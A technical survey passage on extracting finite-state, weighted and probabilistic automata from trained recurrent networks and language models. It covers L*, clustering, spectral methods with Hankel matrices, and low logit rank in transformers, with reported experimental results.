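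In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues tried to recover a grammar they did not know, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. A program generated a random ten-state automaton and used it to label the first 1,000 binary strings, none longer than nine symbols. The researchers trained second-order networks with 6 or 10 hidden units, starting with a small set of strings and adding ten misclassified ones at a time. Three of the four training runs converged.

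Different values of q gave different automata, many of them with more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues chose the smallest automaton that appeared repeatedly across networks and values of q. It had ten states and came from one 10-unit network at q = 2 and from the 6-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4. It was exactly the automaton behind the training strings. The networks made errors on a small share of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually below 1%, while the automaton made none.

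An automaton that is extracted repeatedly from different networks probably leaves out errors peculiar to one network, because those errors are unlikely to recur in others. Choosing such an automaton helps in finding the grammar behind the data, but it is a drawback for describing what a particular network does.

They also extracted automata during training, from a four-unit network that was learning the fourth Tomita grammar. The Tomita grammars are seven small regular languages over 0 and 1, which Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982 and which are still the standard test set. The fourth contains the strings without three 0s in a row, and its minimal automaton has four states. The number of extracted states started low, rose, and then fell as the network learned the language. In the end, every value of q they tried gave four states after minimisation. This agreement partly answers the objection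 that the states come from the observer's choice of cells.

Around the same time, Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also extracted an automaton from a trained second-order network, and reported networks that correctly recognised strings of arbitrary length. In preliminary tests, Giles and colleagues found that first-order networks yielded the same automata as second-order ones, but took longer to train and converged less often.

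The method doesn't scale to larger networks, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. Omlin and Giles, who published a fuller account of it in 1996, used networks with eight hidden values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) point out in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* that later networks have hundreds or thousands. With 50 units, even q = 2 gives about 10^15 cells. An exploration never visits most of them, but it can still go through tens of thousands before it stops finding new ones.

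Another approach is to make the hidden states discrete during training. *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* describes networks that move the hidden state to the nearest corner of the unit cube after every step. Such a network with n units has at most 2^n hidden states, so it is a finite automaton. This makes extraction easy but doesn't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

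### Clustering the hidden states

Clustering replaces the fixed grid with groups of hidden states that the network reaches. We run the network on many strings, record its hidden states and apply an algorithm such as k-means, which places k centres and assigns each hidden state to the nearest one. Each group becomes a state of the automaton, and the exploration then proceeds as it does with grid cells. The automaton has at most k states, however many units the network has.

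The main difficulty is that the distance between hidden states is a poor guide to whether their future outputs differ. Suppose the second unit in the earlier parity network, which the output ignores, instead halves its value at each step and then adds 10 if the symbol is 1. It then ranges from 0 to almost 20, while the first unit is always 1 or −1, so the second unit dominates the distances. The second unit is at least 10 after a 1 and below 10 after a 0. With k = 2, the clusters therefore separate the states by the last symbol read, and the extracted automaton does not track parity, even though the network computes it perfectly.

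A larger k would help in this example, but the method gives no way to determine how large k has to be. Researchers usually try several values and keep the automaton that agrees best with the network on some test strings. Choosing q for cells has the same problem. Both methods fix the partition before extraction begins, so a state that wrongly combines two kinds of prefix is never split.

### Learning from queries with L*

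Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a finite automaton by sending a "teacher" two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string should be accepted. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct on every string and returns a counterexample if it isn't. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018) introduced using a trained recurrent network as the teacher, and Weiss and colleagues later extended that work.

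L* records the network's answers in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows need different states, because the network's answers differ when some suffix is added to both. L* keeps adding prefixes until every symbol leads from every state to a row that already represents a state.

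The parity network with H = 3 can again serve as the example. The table starts with the empty string ε as its only suffix, so each row has one entry:

| Prefix | Network's answer | What the row provides |
|---|---|---|
| ε | reject | the state "even" |
| 1 | accept | the state "odd" |
| 0 | reject | on 0, "even" leads to "even" |
| 10 | accept | on 0, "odd" leads to "odd" |
| 11 | reject | on 1, "odd" leads to "even" |

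The row for 1 differs from the row for ε, so L* adds a second state for 1 and tests the extensions 10 and 11. Their rows match existing ones, so L* proposes the two-state parity automaton after five membership queries.

If the equivalence query now returns the counterexample 001, which the network rejects and the automaton accepts, L* adds 0, 00 and 001 to its list of prefixes. The rows for ε and 00 are equal at first because the network rejects both strings. But the network accepts 1 and rejects 001, so L* adds a column for the suffix 1, which separates them. The rows for ε and 0 stay equal until L* adds a column for the suffix 01. The next automaton therefore has at least four states and describes this network better, though it describes parity worse.

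If some finite automaton matches the network's answers and the teacher makes no mistakes, L* returns the smallest one that does. It runs in time polynomial in the number of states, the alphabet size and the length of the longest counterexample. L* also never proposes an automaton with more states than necessary, so when it produces a large one, no smaller automaton would match the network's answers.

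### Answering equivalence queries from the hidden states

Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but there is no comparable way to answer an equivalence query. One solution is to test random strings, for which the sampling bounds give a guarantee on average error. Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples using a coarse partition of the hidden states, which they refine only where it is too coarse.

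At first, all hidden states belong to one cell. The method explores the cells as before, while the automaton proposed by L* reads the same symbols. If the network and the automaton classify a prefix differently, the method passes that prefix directly to L* as a counterexample.

A conflict also arises when two prefixes u and v lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed automaton. Because the automaton is minimal, there is some suffix s for which it accepts one of the strings us and vs and rejects the other. The method runs the network on both strings. If the network classifies either one differently from the automaton, that string is a new counterexample for L*. If the network matches the automaton on both, it also gives different results for us and vs, so the cell containing u and v is too coarse. The method then splits the cell by training a support vector machine, a classifier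 that looks for a boundary with a wide margin, to separate the two hidden states.

Each such split adds only one cell, so the partition stays small even when the hidden state has hundreds of dimensions. The extraction ends when the exploration finds no more conflicts. If time runs out first, it returns the last automaton that L* proposed.

Ending without a conflict does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent. In the parity network with H = 3, the prefixes ε and 1 conflict in the single initial cell, and a split roughly halfway along each unit's range separates them. Exploration then visits only ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11, finds no conflict and accepts the parity automaton, although the network is wrong on 001.

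Weiss and colleagues guard against this in two ways. The first split cuts along up to ten dimensions at once, which gives a finer initial partition. Before accepting an automaton, the method also checks 100 random strings of up to ten symbols or, for some languages, one string that the network should accept and one that it should reject. Without these precautions, the method mostly accepted the first automaton proposed for networks trained on ten-state languages, and the average agreement was only 54–66%.

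### Comparison on random regular languages

Weiss and colleagues first trained a GRU with 50 hidden units on each of the seven Tomita grammars. Their method recovered all seven automata in less than a second each. L* with random testing did too, in about ten seconds each, so these languages are too easy to show much difference between methods.

They then generated 30 random minimal automata with 5 or 10 states and trained six two-layer networks on each, three GRUs and three LSTMs. The training strings had 1 to 100 symbols, and the networks learned to give the right answer after every prefix. They gave the L* method 30 seconds per network. For k-means, they sampled 5,000 prefixes, built an automaton for each of seven values of k between 1 and 31, and kept the best. For the division into cells, they set q = 2 and a time limit of 500 seconds.

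These results are for ten-state languages over three symbols, averaged over ten networks per row. Agreement is the share of random strings of length 1,000 on which the automaton and the network give the same answer. The cell-based automaton was often still missing transitions when time ran out, so the last column shows how many of these strings it can process.

| Network | Accuracy on its language | L*: states | L*: agreement | k-means: states | k-means: agreement | Cells: states | Cells: strings covered |
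|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units | 91% | 68 | 88% | 6 | 67% | 77,538 | 31% |
| LSTM, 100 units | 99% | 23 | 99% | 12 | 74% | 83,402 | 2% |
| LSTM, 500 units | 100% | 10 | 100% | 12 | 89% | 64,720 | 0% |
| GRU, 50 units | 94% | 76 | 92% | 12 | 83% | 100,417 | 14% |
| GRU, 100 units | 100% | 23 | 100% | 11 | 94% | 103,488 | 6% |
| GRU, 500 units | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 | 98% | 82,378 | 0% |

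L* worked well even on large networks. It worked best on those with 500 units, which behaved on every test like the ten-state automata that had generated their training data. For the 50-unit LSTMs, agreement was 92% at length 10 and 88% at the greater lengths.

The cell-based automata almost always agreed with the network on the strings they covered. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were so many cells that nearly every hidden state may have had its own. Such an automaton mostly records what the network did on the strings explored.

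K-means did about as well as L* on GRUs trained on five-state languages, but much worse on LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues do not determine why. This may be because the values in an LSTM's memory cells can grow without limit, so that units with little effect on the answer dominate the distances k-means uses, as in the parity example above.

The 68-state automata extracted from the 50-unit LSTMs described the networks no better overall than the original ten-state automata did, even though L* added the extra states in response to the networks' actual outputs. The networks classified 91% of their test strings correctly, so the original automata agreed with them on 91% of those strings. The extracted automata agreed with them on 89% of the training strings, which came from the same source. A network that has nearly learned a language can have many small irregularities, and L* has no way to leave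 them out of the automaton.

Allowing more time for extraction doesn't solve this problem. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on ten-state languages over ten symbols, which the smaller networks learned poorly. For 50-unit LSTMs with 74% accuracy, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the size of the extracted automata from 116 to 810 states, but their agreement with the networks on strings of length 1,000 rose only from 85% to 90%. Filling in L*'s table after each counterexample took most of the time, while equivalence queries averaged less than 1.5 seconds each. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient variant, such as the TTT algorithm.

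### Errors in networks that seemed perfect

The same sensitivity to irregularities makes L* good at finding errors that ordinary tests miss. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses written in a 38-symbol alphabet. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extraction showed that the network accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains the required @ sign.

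The extraction did not produce a good automaton for this network. After 178 seconds L* built one with 134 states, but it did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement timed out. K-means returned an automaton that rejected every string, even with up to 100 clusters. Random testing found no counterexample in 400 seconds, apart from the valid address supplied at the start. The experiment shows that the network had not learned the intended language, but it does not show what the network had learned instead.

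Balanced parentheses allow a more direct comparison of guided and random search. The language contains all strings of parentheses and lower-case letters in which the parentheses match, such as a(a)ba. No finite automaton recognises it, but one can recognise it up to any fixed nesting depth. Random strings rarely help find the next depth. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so a random string of length four has a one in 614,656 chance of being (()).

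Weiss and colleagues gave both methods 400 seconds on a GRU and an LSTM that had learned all their training strings:

| Network | Search for counterexamples | Greatest nesting depth | Agreement on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | guided by hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | guided by hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random | 3 | 94.19% |

The guided search produced short counterexamples that mostly added one level of nesting at a time, beginning with (()) and ((())). After eight levels in the GRU, it found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random search never found such an error. The next automaton for the GRU no longer recognised balanced parentheses to any fixed depth, because it also had to account for the network's mistakes. Stopping one counterexample earlier would have produced a simpler but more misleading automaton.

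The method also works on language models, once a rule turns their probabilities into decisions to accept or reject a string. Weiss and colleagues accept a string if the model gives a probability of at least t to each symbol and to the end of the string. With t = 0.1, an LSTM trained only on strings of n a's followed by n b's yielded a series of automata that were correct up to n = 20, when time ran out.

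L* extracted a series of automata from a GRU language model trained on three kinds of matching brackets. The first 24 covered more and more combinations of brackets, and the 24th had 26 states. The 25th had 47 states because the counterexample [([])] led L* to irregularities in the network, which wrongly accepts [([a]]), for example.

For this GRU, Weiss and colleagues also tried counterexamples sampled from the language model itself. The first contained 57 symbols, and L* was still processing it when the 400 seconds ran out. With samples of at most ten symbols, the method produced 23 automata, but the last one accepted `]]]}`, which the network rejects. Long counterexamples can therefore stall L*, and limiting their length can leave mistakes in the automaton.

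### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Unlike L*, which must be able to query the network at will, state merging needs only a record of the network's runs on a set of strings. It starts with a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix in the record, and then merges states that seem equivalent. The idea comes from older algorithms for learning automata from examples. In 2022, Merrill and Tsilivis applied it to recurrent networks, using the hidden states to decide which states to merge. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes this approach and builds on it.

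For parity, suppose the record contains the strings 0, 10 and 11. The tree has five states, one for each of the prefixes ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11. If the network represents "even" as (1, 0) and "odd" as (0, 1), then ε, 0 and 11 share one hidden state, while 1 and 10 share the other. Merging the states in each group gives the two-state parity automaton with all four of its transitions.

The hidden states in a trained network will not be identical, so the method merges two states if the distance between their hidden states is below a threshold d. Classical algorithms use only the examples, so *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* points out that they can merge two quite different states simply because no example contradicts the merger.

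Slimi and colleagues never merge an accepting state with a rejecting one. They compare other pairs of states by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 2 for opposite ones. In the one-unit tanh network for parity whose state keeps its sign but fades, the states after all even prefixes are at distance 0 from each other and merge correctly, however far their values have shrunk. But if a single unit counts letters, its states at 3 and at 7 are also at distance 0, so the method could merge two counts that the network distinguishes.

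### Automata for infinite alphabets

All the methods so far assume a finite alphabet, but many networks read real numbers, such as measurements. Slimi and colleagues handle such inputs with lattice automata, whose transitions carry sets of inputs instead of single symbols. In their experiments, these sets are intervals, such as all numbers from 1.4 to 3.39, and a new number from the same class widens the interval.

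The user first divides the inputs into a finite number of classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The method builds a prefix tree with at most one branch per class at each state, then merges states as before. If two recorded runs pass through the same classes but produce different answers, the division is too coarse and the user has to try a finer one. The finished automaton accepts every recorded string that the network accepted. It may also accept strings that the network rejects, or reject strings whose path never appeared in the record.

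Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars and on real-number versions of them, which replace one symbol with numbers from 0 to 10 and the other with negative numbers down to −10. On the original grammars, the extracted automata had between one and four states and agreed with the networks on all test inputs. They were the same size as the minimal automata if we don't count dead states, from which no continuation leads to acceptance. The automata for the real-number versions had the same sizes.

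These results show that the method works when the division into classes is right. In the real-number versions, though, the correct division has only two classes, and the experimenters knew it in advance. For a network trained on sensor data, finding the relevant boundaries could be the hardest part.

### Transducers from networks trained for extraction

A finite-state transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads input. For example, it can turn "run" and a set of grammatical tags into "runs". *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* extracts transducers from Elman networks trained on real language data with the objective mentioned earlier, which supervises the hidden state at every position.

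Before training, an alignment algorithm matches each part of the output to an input symbol. After training, k-means groups the hidden states, and the most common transitions between groups become the transitions of the transducer. If one symbol often leads from a group to different places or different outputs, a classifier splits the group, much as Weiss and colleagues split a cell. Running the network on extra input strings helps to reveal transitions missing from the training data. Without these strings, accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation data tested.

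The extracted transducers were most successful at inflecting words. They were more accurate than those from two classical learning algorithms in 21 of the 22 languages reported, often by a wide margin. For Zulu, the extracted transducer produced 69% of unseen forms correctly, while both classical algorithms scored 0. Handwritten transducers, which can take an expert about 40 hours each, were more accurate than the extracted ones in 20 languages and equally accurate in Cebuano and Tajik. The extracted transducers also tend to be much larger. The one for Cebuano has 280 states, compared with 30 in the handwritten version.

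Accuracy was only 6% to 60% for converting spelling to pronunciation. The network reads from left to right, so it has to output a sound for the c in "cat" or "cent" before it reads the next letter, which determines the pronunciation. An alignment that delayed the output until the next letter would avoid this problem.

These scores compare the transducers' outputs with correct answers from the data, so they measure how useful the transducers are, not how faithfully they reproduce the networks. The experiments also give little support to the special training objective. On four datasets, networks trained to predict the next aligned pair of symbols, or to tell correct pairs of strings from incorrect ones, yielded transducers of similar accuracy, and no objective was consistently best.

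## How can the outputs show whether a weighted automaton fits?

L* builds a finite automaton with one state for each distinct row in the table of outputs. A weighted automaton can use fewer states, because a row that is a linear combination of other rows needs no state of its own. We therefore count the linearly independent rows to find how many states it needs.

### The Hankel matrix and its rank

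In the Hankel matrix of a function f, the entry for prefix u and suffix v is f(uv). The matrix is infinite, and many of its entries are repeated. For example, f(aab) appears in four places, one for each way to split aab into a prefix and a suffix, either of which can be empty.

Carlyle and Paz in 1971 and Fliess in 1974 proved that some weighted automaton computes f if and only if this matrix has finite rank. The rank is then the number of states in the smallest such automaton.

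Half of the proof is short. If an automaton with n states computes f, then

f(uv) = [α · M(u)] · [M(v) · β],

where M(u) is the product of the matrices for the symbols of u. The left factor is the configuration after u, a row of n numbers, and the right factor is a column of n numbers that depends only on v. The Hankel matrix is therefore a product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, so its rank is at most n. The other half of the proof builds an automaton from the matrix, as the next part of this section explains.

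For letter counting, the corner of the matrix looks like this:

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix a | Suffix aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The rows are all different, but from the third on, each is twice the row above it minus the row above that, so the rank is 2.

No weighted automaton computes the function that is 1 on strings of n a's followed by n b's and 0 elsewhere, because the function's full matrix has infinite rank. With the prefixes a, aa, aaa and the suffixes b, bb, bbb, the entry is 1 where the numbers of a's and b's match and 0 elsewhere, so the block is the 3 × 3 identity matrix. Extending the lists to k prefixes and k suffixes gives the k × k identity matrix, which has rank k, and k can be arbitrarily large.

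### The spectral algorithm

Spectral learning turns a finite block of the Hankel matrix into an automaton. Li and colleagues give the steps, which for a trained network are:

1. Choose a number of states n, a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, with ε in both sets.
2. Query the network on every string uv to fill a block H, and on every string uσv to fill a block H(σ) for each symbol σ.
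3. Factorise H into L · R, where L has n columns and R has n rows.
4. Let r be the row of H for the prefix ε and c the column for the suffix ε. Then compute α = r · R⁺, M(σ) = L⁺ · H(σ) · R⁺ and β = L⁺ · c.

The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when a matrix has one. The formulas work because the rows of L serve as configurations and the columns of R serve as the vectors M(v)β, so the block H(σ) equals L · M(σ) · R. Multiplying by the pseudoinverses of L on the left and R on the right then leaves the transition matrix M(σ).

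For letter counting, the prefixes ε and a and the suffixes ε and a are enough:

| Block | Row for ε | Row for a |
|---|---|---|
| H | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| H(a) | (1, 2) | (2, 3) |
| H(b) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

We can factorise H into L, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and R, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Step 4 then gives the initial vector (1, 0), the final vector (0, 1), the identity matrix for b, and a matrix for a with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). This is the counting automaton. If we instead take L as the identity and R as H, the matrix for a has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 2), but this is the same automaton after a change of basis.

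Filling these blocks requires the function's values on only eight strings, the longest of which has three letters. If the function's rank is 2, these values determine the count on every string.

### What a finite block can show

A block cannot have a higher rank than the full matrix, so its rank is a lower bound on the number of states. If a block has rank 50, no weighted automaton with fewer than 50 states computes the function exactly. But a block of rank 2 does not prove that two states are enough.

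For the counter that stops at 32, the block with all prefixes and suffixes of up to 16 *a*'s has 289 entries, none of which involves more than 32 *a*'s. This block has rank 2, while the full matrix has rank 33. From the block, the spectral algorithm returns a counter that never stops, which is wrong from the 33rd *a* onwards.

To get an upper bound on the number of states, we need to know something about the network itself. If we know that some weighted automaton with N states computes the function, then all prefixes and suffixes of up to N − 1 symbols are enough to find the minimum number of states, for the same reason that a finite check can decide whether two weighted automata are equivalent. For a linear second-order network, the number of hidden units is such a bound. For other trained networks, we usually don't have one.

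Small errors in a network's outputs can raise the rank. If a network gives 4.01 instead of 4 for the string aaaa, the 3 × 3 block above has rank 3. Almost any block from a trained network has full rank for this reason, so the exact rank is of little use. The usual remedy is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices and assigns each a size, called its singular value. Keeping the n largest terms gives the closest matrix of rank n.

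With exact counts, the singular values of the 3 × 3 block are 6.87, 0.87 and 0. The error in one entry raises the last value to about 0.0017. The large gap between 0.87 and 0.0017 suggests a two-state automaton plus a small error. When the singular values fall gradually, they do not determine the number of states, so the user has to choose it.

Truncation also doesn't guarantee accuracy on long strings, because small errors in a transition matrix can build up, as in the counter with 1.001 in place of a 1.

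### The best small automaton over one letter

Truncation usually destroys the repetition that makes a matrix a Hankel matrix. In the 3 × 3 block for letter counting, the value for aa appears three times. In the closest rank-one matrix, the entry for prefix ε and suffix aa is 1.65, while the entry for prefix a and suffix a is 2.03. No function on strings can produce this table, because both entries are values for aa. The automaton the algorithm builds from it therefore need not be the best one of its size.

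*Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) solves this problem for one-letter alphabets. It uses a 1971 theorem by Adamyan, Arov and Krein about infinite Hankel matrices over one letter. Under mild conditions, at least one of the rank-k matrices closest to the original is itself a Hankel matrix. The distance is the spectral norm of the difference between the two matrices, which is the largest factor by which that difference can stretch a vector. The smallest possible distance is the (k + 1)-th singular value of the original matrix.

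A language model with a one-letter alphabet is a probability distribution over string lengths. The algorithm queries the model on strings up to some length and returns an automaton with k states. This automaton's distance from the model exceeds the smallest distance possible with k states by at most twice the total probability of the unqueried strings. If the queried strings have 99.9% of the total probability, the excess is at most 0.002.

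The spectral norm also limits the error on strings directly, because the squared errors on all strings add up to at most the square of the norm. This guarantees a bound for every string, which random testing cannot do. The guarantee requires the model's probabilities to add up to 1, and it is weak for rare strings, since an error of 0.002 can be far larger than the string's probability.

The proof treats strings as whole numbers, which works only when a string's length determines the string. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) addresses alphabets of several letters, where the order of symbols matters.

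### Why logits and probabilities need separate tests

The rank depends on which output we put in the table. Many networks first compute an unrestricted number, called a logit, and then apply a sigmoid or softmax to get a probability. Suppose the logit after a string is n, the number of a's in the string. The table of logits has rank 2, but the table of probabilities 1/(1 + e^(−n)) has infinite rank.

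To see why, consider strings of a's only. If a function of n has finite rank, then after finitely many initial values it is a sum of finitely many terms, each a polynomial in n times a power λⁿ. For n ≥ 1, however, the sigmoid is the infinite sum

1 − e^(−n) + e^(−2n) − e^(−3n) + …,

in which every term has a different base. No finite sum can equal it. Yet a few terms come very close. The first three need only three states, and for two a's they give 0.883 instead of 0.881. Infinite rank therefore rules out an exact weighted automaton without ruling out a good small one.

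Probabilities can also have finite rank when their logarithms have infinite rank. For example, suppose a source chooses at the start, with equal chances, between two ways of producing letters. One produces an *a* at each step with probability 1/2, and the other does so with probability 1/3. The probability that the first n letters are all *a*'s is half of (1/2)ⁿ + (1/3)ⁿ, which has rank 2, while its logarithm has infinite rank.

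For finite automata, it matters much less whether the table contains logits or probabilities. If the output depends only on which of m states the machine is in, the table has at most m different rows, and applying a function to every entry can't increase that number. A network that behaves like a small finite automaton should therefore give low ranks for both. If only the logits have low rank, a weighted automaton followed by a sigmoid or softmax is the better description.

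With a language model, the tester must also choose whether to use the probability of the next symbol or of the whole string. Whole-string probabilities are often tiny, especially for long strings. A truncated decomposition minimises the sum of squared errors, so it mostly fits the short strings.

### Weighted automata from networks trained on synthetic data

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018) ran the first large test of spectral extraction, using whole-string probabilities, in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*. They took 48 problems from PAutomaC, a competition on learning probabilistic machines. The machines that generated the data have 6 to 73 states and alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. For each problem, the researchers trained a network with two GRU layers to predict the next symbol. They then filled Hankel blocks by querying the network on randomly built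 strings, without using its hidden states or training data, and tried ranks from 1 to 100.

Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a set of strings better. They divided the network's perplexity by the automaton's, so a ratio of 1 means both predict the original machine's strings equally well. The best ratio was above 0.93 on 45 of the 47 problems in their results table, and was 0.37 and 0.75 on the other two. Some automata were very small. One, for problem 24, had only five states, and its perplexity ratio and ranking score were both above 0.998.

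Two models can predict a third equally well and still differ from each other. On problem 21, the best automaton had a slightly lower perplexity than the network, with a ratio of 1.05. But when Ayache and colleagues compared the automata's next-symbol rankings with the network's, no automaton for this problem scored above 0.54. Over the whole table, the best ranking score was above 0.9 on 28 problems and below 0.8 on 12. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because Ayache and colleagues chose the rank and block size that scored best on the test strings.

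The automata also gave negative values to some strings. On problem 34, this happened for 41% of the test strings, although the perplexity ratio was 0.999. Ayache and colleagues replaced negative values with 10^(−30) before computing perplexity. Their formula weights each string by its probability, so such a small value on a likely string would have ruined the score. The affected strings must therefore have been very unlikely, which means the automaton modeled common strings well but rare ones poorly.

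Eyraud and Ayache continued this line of work in 2020, the same year Okudono and colleagues published a method based on L* instead of a fixed block. Balle and Mohri had introduced the weighted version of L* in 2015. In it, a prefix adds a state only if its row is not a linear combination of the existing rows. Because a network's outputs are never exact, Okudono's method treats singular values below a threshold as zero, and it lowers the threshold if the same counterexample keeps coming back.

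Okudono and colleagues generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and outputs between 0 and 1, and trained two-layer LSTMs to reproduce them on strings of up to 20 symbols. They counted a string as a counterexample if the outputs of the network and the extracted automaton differed by at least 0.05. Averaged over all settings, the mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02. Whether that is small depends on how much the outputs vary. If the outputs were spread evenly over an interval of width 0.07, always giving the middle value would produce about the same error.

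The search for counterexamples used the map from hidden states to configurations described earlier. On networks trained on uniformly random strings, this guided search had no clear advantage over trying strings in order of length. The plain search reached an error of 0.00042, compared with 0.00044 for the guided search, in about the same time. The guided search did better when the training strings followed a restrictive pattern, so that many strings were unlike anything the network had seen.

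The extracted automata were larger than the originals, with an average of 38.2 states when the originals had 20 states and 15 symbols. The extra states probably reflect how the networks deviate from the automata they learned from, as with the oversized finite automata that L* extracts from imperfect networks. The number of states in an extracted automaton is therefore a poor estimate of the number in the original.

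They also tried a function that no weighted automaton computes. It is 0 on strings with unbalanced parentheses and 1 − (1/2)^N on balanced ones, where N is the nesting depth. Prefixes of opening parentheses and suffixes of closing ones give an infinite diagonal block with no zeros on the diagonal, so the rank is infinite. From an LSTM trained on this function, the method extracted automata that handled parentheses correctly to depth one, or to depth two with a more thorough search. The structure of both automata was easy to read, but neither result shows what nesting depth the network itself could handle.

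### Probabilistic deterministic automata

In 2019, Weiss and colleagues adapted L* to build a probabilistic deterministic automaton. The algorithm's table contains next-symbol probabilities instead of whole-string probabilities, so the entries don't shrink toward zero as strings get longer. The table starts with one column for each symbol of the alphabet and one for the end of the string.

The method treats two rows as equal if each entry differs by at most a tolerance t. This can allow several ways to sort prefixes into states, so the method first divides the rows into groups in which every pair is within the tolerance. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups after the same symbol. Each resulting group becomes a state, whose probabilities are averaged over its prefixes, with more weight given to more likely prefixes. To look for counterexamples, the method samples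 strings from both the network and the automaton and checks every prefix of each string.

Learning a weighted automaton is much easier when you can query the network than when you have only a fixed sample. Weiss and colleagues note that one earlier method needs about 13 million sampled strings for an automaton with two states and two symbols.

On trained networks, the new method often had a lower word error rate and a better ranking score than spectral extraction. Both scores measure next-symbol prediction, which the tolerance also controls, whereas the spectral method fits whole strings. The comparison therefore favours the new method for predicting the next symbol. It doesn't show that the networks are closer to deterministic automata than to weighted ones, because the two methods also fit different outputs.

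### Low logit rank in large language models

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) apply the rank test to the logits of much larger models. They build a matrix with a row for each history, meaning the text so far. Each column pairs a future, meaning a continuation of that text, with a possible next token. A token is the symbol these models read, a word or part of a word. Each entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the future.

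Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Golowich and colleagues shift the logits to average 0 over all tokens. This gives a Hankel matrix with a list of numbers in each position instead of a single number. Li and colleagues explain that the rank theorem also holds for this kind of matrix. A linear second-order network with n hidden units and a softmax output therefore has a logit matrix of rank at most n.

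The full matrix is too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They also used smaller samples from other sources, such as scientific papers and computer code. The trained models were four transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b) and one recurrent model, Mamba-1.4b. None of them was an LSTM, a GRU or any other network with a nonlinear recurrent update.

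In all five trained models, a low-rank matrix approximated the logit matrix well. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most of the matrices and equal to 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

Whether the required rank grows with the size of the matrix depends on whether α is above or below 1/2. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out, which are proportional to i^(−2α). If α is above 1/2, this sum stays finite however large the matrix becomes, so any chosen relative error can be achieved with a rank that doesn't depend on the matrix's size. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

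Singular values that follow a power law suggest that a weighted automaton can approximate the network but not match it exactly. A matrix of rank n has only n nonzero singular values, whereas a power law never reaches zero. If the law continues in larger matrices, the exact rank is infinite.

Even the approximation can require a very high rank. The relative error falls in proportion to r^(1/2 − α), which for α = 0.536 is r^(−0.036), so halving the error would take about 230 million times the rank. This α is also only just above the threshold of 1/2, and Golowich and colleagues report that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. They regard it as essentially stable, but one can't tell from their samples whether it stays above 1/2 for all histories and futures.

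The decay in singular values is still a real finding about these models, because a matrix of independent random numbers has singular values of nearly equal size. The output layer doesn't explain the decay either. Its limited width keeps the rank low when we look only one token ahead, but for longer futures it would allow ranks that grow exponentially with length.

The low-rank structure also depends on training. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, well below the threshold. Early in training, the error of the low-rank approximations dropped sharply, then rose slowly towards its final value. Golowich and colleagues leave open why this happens.

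Another experiment comes closer to testing for a state. In a weighted automaton, if one history's configuration is a linear combination of others, the same combination relates their outputs for every future. Golowich and colleagues shuffled tokens among the futures for OLMo-1b to turn them into nonsense, then compared the linear relations between histories before and after. The relations overlapped far more than they would by chance. They also overlapped between different trained models, which suggests they come partly from the language and not just from one network.

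### Input-switched affine networks

Exact low rank corresponds to the input-switched affine networks that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. Replacing the added vectors with an extra hidden unit that always equals 1 makes such a network a linear second-order network with a softmax output.

Golowich and colleagues study language models over strings of a fixed length T. They prove that an input-switched network with d hidden units can compute such a model if and only if the model's logit matrices have rank at most d wherever we cut the string into history and future. The network may use different matrices at each position.

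An ordinary network, with the same matrices at every position, can do the same with T · d hidden units. It keeps a separate block of d units for each position and moves the state to the next block after each token. With d = 100 and T = 1,000, this takes 100,000 units. The state becomes zero after the last position, so the theorem concerns agreement up to a given length. If the logit matrix over strings of every length has rank d, the rank theorem for several outputs gives a stronger result, because a network with the same matrices at every position then needs only d units.

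### Learning a low-rank model from queries

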